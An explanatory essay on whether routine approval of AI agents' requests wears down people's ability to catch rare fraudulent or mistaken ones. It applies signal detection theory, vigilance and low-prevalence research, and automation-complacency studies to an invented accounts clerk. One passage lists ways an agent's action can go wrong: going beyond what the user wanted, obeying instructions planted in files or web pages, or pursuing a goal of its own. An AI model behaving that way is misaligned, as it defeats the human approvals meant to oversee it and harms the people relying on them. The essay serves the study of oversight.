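# Routine delegation to AI agents and people's ability to spot abnormal requests

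## What is the worry about routine delegation to AI agents?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, files, a web browser or a payment account. People who work with agents regularly decide which requests to approve. Their own agent may request permission to pay an invoice or delete a folder, or someone else's agent may request a document or an appointment. Nearly all of these requests are legitimate. The worry is that a steady run of legitimate requests makes people worse at noticing the rare one that is mistaken, manipulated or fraudulent.

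An accounts clerk at a company with several hundred suppliers might use an agent that reads incoming invoices, matches each to a purchase order and asks the clerk to approve payment. By mid-afternoon the clerk has approved sixty requests, all of them sound. The next request is to change a packaging supplier's bank details before Friday's payment run. The agent's summary looks like the previous sixty, and it comes with an email that appears to be from the supplier, announcing a move to a new bank. A criminal sent the email from an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter. The clerk approves the change without calling the phone number already on file, which would have exposed the fraud, and Friday's payment goes to the criminal.

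The day is invented, but companies already sell the software for it. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company offers agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders, write to vendors and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. Braintree's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), a supplier's press text, describes Microsoft agents that can automate accounts payable from end to end. Criminals who pose as suppliers, colleagues or executives already take large sums from companies, a crime called business email compromise. Agents may reduce the number of people in a position to stop it. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), a company that gives one agent access to email, procurement and payments can reduce decades of financial controls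 to a single identity. In such a company, the clerk's click may be the last human check.

### Approving one's own agent, and answering other people's

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop around a language model. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. The software can also pause the loop to show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it.

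Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons a proposed action can be bad. The agent may go further than the user wanted, make an honest mistake such as taking a shared database for a test copy, follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The clerk's case adds a fifth, in which the agent works as intended but passes on a stranger's lie.

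A person who approves their own agent's proposals usually knows the purpose of the task and can check each proposal against it. The prompts come from one source in one format, and there can be a great many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how coding agents treat users' files, describes people who switch approval off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Developers are also removing prompts. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would by default replace action-by-action approval in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans.

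Someone who receives a request from another person's AI agent has not seen the agent's instructions and may not know whom it acts for, or whether it acts for anyone. Companies have begun to offer agents that make such requests. Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reported that Google is testing calls by its Gemini assistant with owners of one phone model. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) noted that Meta's Muse had launched a similar service for US businesses and guessed that British organisations have a few years before such callers become mainstream. Loosemore also asked whether a customer might be entitled to have an agent call as a "reasonable adjustment",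 the British legal term for accommodating a disability, in which case a business could not simply refuse all calls from agents to protect itself.

Evidence about how well people do one of these jobs does not settle how well they do the other. For example, we can learn little about whether a receptionist can recognise an impostor's agent from an experiment in which programmers approve commands from their own coding agent. The clerk's bad request belongs partly to both jobs, because the company's own agent asked for approval but the idea came from outside.

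### Counting what a reviewer catches

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, provides terms for measuring how well people spot bad requests. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. Here the signal is a bad request. Stopping a bad request is a hit, approving one is a miss, and stopping a sound request is a false alarm. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are bad.

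The table gives five imaginary reviewers the same 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad, so that prevalence is 1%.

| Reviewer | Hits (of 10) | Misses | False alarms (of 990) | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Useless | 0 | 10 | 10 | 99.0% |
| Wary | 8 | 2 | 50 | 94.2% |
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | 7 | 98.8% |
| Inattentive | 5 | 5 | 50 | 94.5% |

The lenient and the inattentive reviewer each miss five bad requests, for different reasons. Suppose that every request gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Sound requests cluster around a low value and bad ones around a higher value, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two clusters in standard deviations, or how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before stopping a request.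 With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z (the inverse of the normal distribution) converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The wary reviewer has H = 0.8 and F of about 0.05, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0.4. The lenient reviewer has nearly the same d′ but a c of 1.2. This reviewer can tell good from bad about as well as the wary one but demands more evidence before objecting. The inattentive reviewer has a lower d′ of 1.6, and raises as many false alarms as the wary one but catches less.

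Researchers already score how people handle suspicious email this way. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, participants rated 40 emails from definitely safe to definitely suspicious, and scored a hit when they called a phishing email suspicious.

The first two rows of the table show that a high approval rate doesn't by itself reveal whether a reviewer is catching frauds. If 990 of 1,000 requests are sound and ten are frauds, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests. A reviewer who rejects ten sound requests and approves all ten frauds has the same approval rate. Anthropic infers from a 97% approval rate in Claude Code that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern routine commands. The inference may be right, but flawless reviewers would also have approved 97% of the prompts if 97% were sound.

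Changes in the approval rate are hardly more informative. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers of agents' code approved more as they gained experience, but could not rule out that the code had improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may also reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A steady rate isn't reassuring either. If 1% of requests are bad, how reviewers handle them can change the approval rate by at most one percentage point. The inattentive reviewer misses more than twice as many bad requests as the wary one, but their approval rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

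To measure how well people detect bad requests, researchers need to know which requests were bad, and the surest way to know is to plant them. False alarms also need to be counted, because a reviewer who refuses every request catches all the bad ones. Bad requests are rare, which makes detection harder to measure. With only ten, the difference between eight hits and five could easily be luck, and a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z-score. The usual correction is to add half a hit to the number of hits and one to the total number of bad requests, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

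### Four claims inside the worry

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state the worry most strongly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who delegate have fewer occasions to look for evidence and doubt what they see, so their skill and their grasp of the situation decay, and they are least prepared when the rare failure comes. They also answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference in workload is real, but it does not show that the damage lasts, or even that every part of the alleged damage occurs, since some parts can occur without the others.

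After many harmless requests, people pay less attention and read less of each one. The best test would be to plant bad requests in a long run of harmless ones. If people stop fewer of them late in the run than early on, while their false alarms hold steady or rise, their sensitivity (d′) has fallen. A stable d′ over weeks of exposure would count against the claim. A hit rate that is low from the first day is not evidence of a fall, because the prompt may never have contained the information people needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that coding agents' prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval design, adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Shorter reading times are also ambiguous, because people get faster with practice.

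**People grow more lenient.** They still notice odd details but need stronger signs that something is wrong before they object. Hits (abnormal requests flagged) and false alarms (normal requests flagged) would then both fall, while d′, the measure of how well people tell the two apart, would stay the same. If false alarms did not fall, that would count against the claim.

Leniency is not always a mistake, however. The best criterion depends on how rare bad requests are and on what is at stake. It can be stated as a threshold, β*, for how many times likelier a request's features must be in a bad request than in a sound one before stopping it pays:

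β* = (share sound ÷ share bad) × (stake in a sound request ÷ stake in a bad one)

"Stake" means the value of deciding rightly plus the loss from deciding wrongly. At 1% prevalence the first ratio is 99, so with equal stakes the clerk should stop a request only if its features are at least 99 times as likely in a bad request as in a sound one. But a bad request might carry a thousand times the stake of a sound one, for example when the choice is between risking a diverted payment and making a two-minute phone call. The threshold then drops to about 0.1, and the clerk should check even some requests that look more like sound ones than bad ones. A clerk who has seen a thousand harmless invoices may therefore be right to relax about invoices but wrong to relax about bank details as well.

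Falling attention and growing leniency are hard to separate in practice. The usual term "approval fatigue", which means approving prompts with little attention after seeing many of them, covers both. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity each called it a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Suppose the wary reviewer starts to approve every second request unread. Hits drop to four and false alarms to 25, so d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.7 while the criterion, c, rises from 0.4 to 1.1. Someone who looked only at c would conclude that the reviewer had become more lenient, when the reviewer had in fact stopped reading half the prompts. Evidence of reading, such as whether the clerk opened the attachment, would help to tell the two apart.

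**Unusual features stop being informative.** This claim is about changes in the requests, so it could hold even if reviewers stay fully attentive. For example, if 1% of requests are fraudulent, and half of the fraudulent requests but only 1% of legitimate ones are stiffly worded and sent at three in the morning, a request like that has about a one in three chance of being fraudulent. If agents then work through the night and write stiffly, so that a quarter of legitimate requests look the same, the chance drops to 2%. A clerk who ignores the hour and tone has correctly learned that they are now weak evidence of fraud. The claim would be supported if studies found that such features had become more common among legitimate requests and that people detected fraud less well despite looking just as hard as before. But if legitimate agents send very uniform requests, a forged one might stand out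 more.

**The loss carries over to settings without agents.** When the agent is down, a clerk reading a colleague's email or taking a supplier's call misses an abnormal request they would once have caught. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. This makes the claim plausible but does not test it on fraudulent requests. A proper test would randomly assign people to work with or without agents for a long period, and give both groups the same agent-free task before and after. If detection recovered as soon as the agent was gone, the harm would come from the work arrangement rather than a lasting change in the person. Comparing heavy users with light users would not be enough, because people who check less may be the ones who delegate more.

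## Why do people miss rare events?

Psychologists have studied missed rare events since the Second World War and have found two effects that could each make the clerk miss a fraud. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection the longer a person keeps watch, so the clerk would be worse at spotting fraud at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It could affect the clerk from the start of the day, and a break would not help because frauds would be just as rare afterwards.

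### Two hours in front of a clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He studied the problem in the laboratory and published the results in 1948. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step each second. Observers had to report when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps.

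According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Observers who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour recovered fully. Mackworth also told some observers to expect more signals when an imaginary aircraft entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. A telephone message urging observers to try harder brought a sharp improvement.

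Later experiments found the same shape of decline at different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. Detection falls from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies and found that the decline was small for signals that stayed still, and had essentially ended after about 35 minutes. Moving or changing signals produced larger declines, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. Teichner also complained that few of the experimenters had properly measured detection before the watch began, so it was often uncertain what level the decline started from.

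The traditional explanation for the decline is that watching for rare events gives people too little to do, so they get bored and become less alert. Grier (2003) countered that people who have just finished a vigilance task report a high mental workload on a standard questionnaire, which suggests that the task is tedious but not restful. A rival explanation is that sustained watching uses up attention faster than people can restore it.

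Observers may instead report fewer signals because they learn how rare the signals are, without any mental resource running out. Training usually packs many signals into a short time, so new observers expect too many and report fewer as the true rate becomes clear. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies that supported this account. In the version Gawron (2019) describes in *The Watching*, an observer who reports fewer signals comes to believe that signals are rarer, demands more evidence before reporting one, and so reports even fewer.

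### What changes during the watch

If attention runs out, sensitivity (d′) should fall, but if observers are adjusting their expectations, the criterion should rise and d′ should stay the same. By the late 1970s, most reviewers attributed the decline in detections mainly to a change in the criterion. See and colleagues challenged this view in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of the watch in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.73 and a median of 0.55.

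The size of the loss depended on the task. When people judged letters, digits or other symbols and could see everything they needed, the predicted loss was near zero at five items a minute and about 0.5 at sixty. When they had to compare each symbol with something they remembered, the pace made little difference. The clerk, with sixty requests by mid-afternoon, works far more slowly than any of these observers. On this evidence, a clerk who can see the old and new bank details side by side should show a smaller loss over the day than one who has to remember the old ones.

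Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that much of the measured loss could be an illusion. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that observers raise hardly any false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall. Suppose an observer becomes stricter with no change in d′, so that hits drop from 80% to 54% and the true false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.1%. Among 100 harmless items, the experimenter would expect one false alarm early in the watch and none later. With the usual correction for counts of zero, the measured d′ would drop from about 3.0 to 2.7, although the true value stayed at about 3.2.

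Thomson and colleagues tested whether floor effects could make people seem to lose sensitivity when they hadn't. They had people pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. One group also saw occasional names of other creatures, which tempted them into false alarms. When the analysis included only responses to the four-legged animals and the tempting words, people's criterion had shifted but their sensitivity (d′) had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can create a false loss of sensitivity, but don't think this justifies concluding that real losses never occur.

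McCarley and Yamani (2021) tried to get around the problem by varying the strength of the signal. They plotted how often 99 young adults reported a signal at each strength, at the start of the task and at the end. A loss of sensitivity flattens this curve, while a stricter criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses of attention keep it from reaching 100%, even for signals that anyone paying attention would notice. By the end of the task, the curve had changed in all three ways.

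Later studies cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the same method to 553 people who did a different task, and found a stricter criterion and more lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to the criterion. It therefore seems likely that tired observers can still tell a signal from a non-signal when they look, but look less reliably and want more evidence before they speak up.

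### Targets that are rare from the start

Mackworth's observers watched for a rare event over a long period, so the clock test can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied rarity directly. They asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that resembled X-rayed luggage. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that volunteers had to search about 2,000 pictures to see even a handful of tools when tools were rare, compared with a few hundred pictures when half contained one. Cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. False alarms fell, as expected if the volunteers had become stricter about what counted as a tool.

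Many laboratories have repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The criterion was much stricter at low prevalence (standardised difference 1.80), while sensitivity hardly differed (0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its existence, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, but fraud in an office may be much rarer.

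People miss rare events partly because they stop searching sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account in which a searcher has one threshold for calling something a target and another for ending the search. A clerk whose threshold for ending the search had dropped might check the supplier's name and the amount, and approve the request before reaching the bank details. People also miss rare targets because they respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they catch many of the resulting misses themselves if they can correct their answers. The clerk may notice the odd address a second after clicking "approve", but that helps only if the software lets them undo the approval.

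Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied this question using email in *Hacking the Human*. Their participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the mail. This experiment is the most like the clerk's job, but at 1% each participant saw only three attacks, so it measures individual performance only crudely.

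People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An accounts office might therefore catch most duplicate invoices, which turn up every month, but miss a forged request to change bank details, which may turn up once in several years.

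### What an ideal reviewer would do

The threshold β* from the previous section rises as bad requests become rarer, so even an ideal reviewer, who knows the prevalence and the costs, would miss more of them. To see how many, suppose that suspicion scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound requests and on d′ for bad ones. A request with score x is then e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from the bad group as from the sound one, if the groups are equally common. The reviewer should stop the request when this ratio exceeds β*. Solving for x gives the score at which to start stopping requests:

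x* = d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′

Suppose d′ is 2 and both kinds of error are equally costly. At 50% prevalence, β* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cutoff x* is 1, halfway between the two averages. At 1% prevalence, β* is 99 and its logarithm is about 4.6, so x* rises to 3.3, a score that few normal or abnormal requests reach.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | x* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
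|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer can tell good requests from bad ones equally well in every row. Among 1,000 requests of which ten are bad, the reviewer with a threshold of 3.3 makes about 9.5 errors on average, nearly all misses. Keeping the threshold at 1.0 would produce about 159 errors, nearly all false alarms. Approving everything unread would produce ten. If the two kinds of error were equally harmful, reading the requests would hardly be worth the effort.

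Misses and false alarms seldom cost the same in a payments office. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two ratios in β* cancel out, and this ideal threshold returns to 1.0. The reviewer should then accept 157 false alarms to catch about eight frauds.

The table also shows how agents could reduce detection without tiring reviewers. If agents bring in ten times as many legitimate requests and the number of frauds stays the same, the prevalence of fraud falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. A reviewer who cared only about the number of errors would go from catching one fraud in ten to catching almost none. Each missed fraud would still cost the same amount, so a reviewer who weighed costs properly would still have good reason to check the expensive requests.

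People may learn how often something happens more readily than they weigh the consequences of missing it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a study that varied both the rewards for finding targets and how often the targets appeared, frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. Unequal rewards still helped people find the rare targets quickly and accurately, so the tendency isn't fixed. But the volunteers could learn the rewards by collecting them, whereas most clerks will never have lost a large payment to a fraudster.

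### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Some experiments have found the opposite. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each dot was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call some of the purple ones blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. If a clerk's idea of a suspicious request changed in the same way, then after a long run of honest invoices the clerk would start phoning to check slightly odd requests that they would once have let through.

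Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had two groups search for a letter T among Ls, with targets in 80% of the displays in some blocks and 20% in others. One group of 106 people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets were rare, they missed more of them and gave up sooner on displays without one. The other 98 people got no feedback. They did not reliably miss more targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms, as Levari's results would predict.

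Caruso and colleagues also found, across studies, that people shifted further towards strictness when they got feedback after each trial. They suggest that a searcher who keeps hearing "correct, nothing there" becomes sure that targets are rare. Without that confirmation, a long run of "nothing there" answers may make people wonder whether they are missing something. But in several tasks closer to real work, such as spotting road hazards or abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed most of the strictness without reliably making people more suspicious than before.

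The clerk gets lopsided feedback. A needless phone call gets an answer within minutes, often from a supplier annoyed at the delay. After approving a request, the clerk hears nothing if it was sound, and nothing if it was fraudulent until the real supplier asks where the money is. A clerk who takes silence for confirmation would be in much the same position as Cox's first group, and should become more lenient. Suspicion would more plausibly widen in someone who marks requests as odd and never learns the outcome. Levari's effect also depends on the target becoming rarer, as the blue dots did, and someone who has seen almost no bad requests from the first day has no earlier standard to widen.

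### From a dial to months of requests

Observers in Mackworth's clock test could not pause the pointer, and a skipped step was gone in a second, whereas an approval prompt stays open until someone answers it. This matters a lot, because vigilance researchers have long found that detection holds up better when the signal stays in view. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, in which detection barely declined over several hours, although people missed many signals from the start. A programmer who answers prompts from a coding agent all afternoon is closer to the clock test than a clerk who handles a request every few minutes and does other things in between.

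A lapse of attention also has different consequences at an approval prompt. An observer who stopped looking at the clock missed the signal by doing nothing, whereas an action awaiting approval doesn't go ahead until someone clicks. The lapses that McCarley and Yamani measured would become dangerous in an office if clicking had become so routine that people kept doing it without looking.

Rarity explains misses in slow, scattered work much better than time on task does. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as before. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. In ordinary work, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers,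 more than double the rate in the concentrated session, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Clinics give radiologists only partial feedback, but years of practice had presumably taught them how rare cancer is. Employers could plant test requests in routine work in the same way, both to measure misses and to reduce them.

One weakness of the comparison is that the hospital and the test session differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the session sent no real patient for further tests, and this alone could have made the radiologists more willing to report a cancer. Another is that the images contained all the available evidence, while a forged change of bank details may look perfect on screen, so that only a phone call would reveal it.

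Evans and colleagues also did not measure whether the radiologists got worse over the nine months. They compared performance when cancers were rare with performance when they were common, and a person could reach the stricter criterion in the first week and stay there for years. People may be able to shift back to a looser criterion. Wolfe reports that a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers find rare ones afterwards, with some evidence that it helps airport screeners too. The effects of early experience can also last. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test. A clerk who learned the job before the agent arrived, and handled a few forged invoices then, might keep an advantage over one who has only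 ever approved the agent's requests. However, the experiments followed people over test sessions, so they don't show whether such an advantage would last through a career.

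## Do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

The observers in those experiments had to find the rare event themselves, whereas the clerk sees a request only after the agent has matched the invoice to a purchase order and found nothing wrong. That gives the clerk one more reason not to look hard. Researchers call it automation complacency when people check an automated system too little because it has usually worked. They have looked for it mostly in simulated cockpits. These experiments show that people can miss many of a machine's failures, but researchers disagree about whether those people were doing anything wrong.

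### The work that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation tends to leave people the work they are worst at. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, leaving the operator mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's experiments to argue that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. That claim is too strong, because Mackworth's observers lost little accuracy in that time.

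Bainbridge also argues that even an alert operator may be unable to check an automatic system's work properly. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot redo the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The clerk is in this position if the agent has compared an invoice with two years of orders and shows a three-line summary. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which produce plans and intermediate results faster than their users can review them. Bainbridge proposed that the computer make decisions using methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where this is less efficient. Few buyers of agents will want that, because speed is much of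 what they are paying for.

People who only watch also know less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A clerk who sees only the final approval prompt hasn't followed the correspondence with the supplier and may not know that it never discusses banking by email. Bainbridge also expected unused skills to fade, but people who still have the skill to spot a problem can fail to check for one.

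Bainbridge doubted that simple measures could force people to pay attention. Some plants made operators log instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a clerk can click "approve" without reading. Making the computer fail more often might keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it. In one study she described, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

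### A flight simulation with unreliable help

Bainbridge asserted, without an experiment, that operators stop watching a machine properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the idea on 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. The volunteers had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for pointers that moved out of place. A program normally detected a displaced pointer, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light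 stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In one group the program's reliability was constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for half of the volunteers and nine (56.25%) for the rest. In the other group the number alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Each person completed 12 blocks over four sessions.

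After the fourth block, volunteers in the group with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the program's failures. The rate stayed low in the group with constant reliability, and Parasuraman and colleagues report that the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. Both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without the program. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, so that the volunteers had to catch every problem themselves, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

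Participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The experimenters had told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, while warning that the program was not completely reliable. Both groups received these instructions, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups. Employers who buy an agent so that staff can do other things give much the same instructions.

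The effect also appeared only when people had other tasks to do at the same time. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. A clerk who sets aside half an hour for approvals should therefore do better than one who answers prompts while writing emails.

High reliability may matter less than the word "complacency" suggests. Within the constant group, volunteers whose program caught 14 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose program caught nine. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that the harm would come from consistent behavior, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device if it behaves the same way each time they encounter it.

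Later results are mixed. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, describe a repeat of the experiment with 24 people. Those whose automation had constant high reliability caught fewer failures than every other group, including the one with constant low reliability. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) studied 96 people who monitored displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Detection hardly changed with reliability but got worse when the workload rose.

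All of these machines failed far more often than a company would tolerate in an agent. Even the better program in the 1993 experiment left the volunteer to catch two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a clerk might meet one forged request a year. These detection rates therefore can't be applied to an office. If the low-prevalence effect holds there too, the clerk could well catch a smaller share.

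### Errors of omission and commission

An agent can mislead a person by failing to mention a problem or by recommending the wrong action. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka calls the resulting human mistakes errors of omission and errors of commission, respectively. Automation bias is the tendency to make these errors.

Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, gave 80 students a simple flight simulation. It contained 100 events that required them to press a button, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

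| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Yet they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently rely on a tool they underrate, so telling the clerk how often the agent errs may not change what the clerk does.

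The students with the aid did better overall, which complicates the view in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that the experiment was a warning about modern cockpit design. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The aid was a net gain unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be the case in a payments office. An agent that catches a dozen duplicate invoices may still leave the company worse off if the clerk comes to trust it and approves one forged change of bank details.

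Approving the forged request would be partly an error of omission, since the agent never mentioned the one-letter difference in the sender's address. People seem to find it hard to notice when automation fails to flag a problem. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

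Experience does not seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. They found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

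In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the aid's wrong instructions) but not errors of omission (missing events the aid had not announced). Crews did no better than people working alone on either type of error, so a second approver who relies on the same agent may add little. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU's AI Act expects human overseers to be able to stay vigilant against automation bias, but this evidence suggests that reminding them to do so will not be enough.

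### Did they check too little?

A missed failure does not by itself show that anyone was complacent, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000. Someone with three tasks has to look away from each at times, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. They are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

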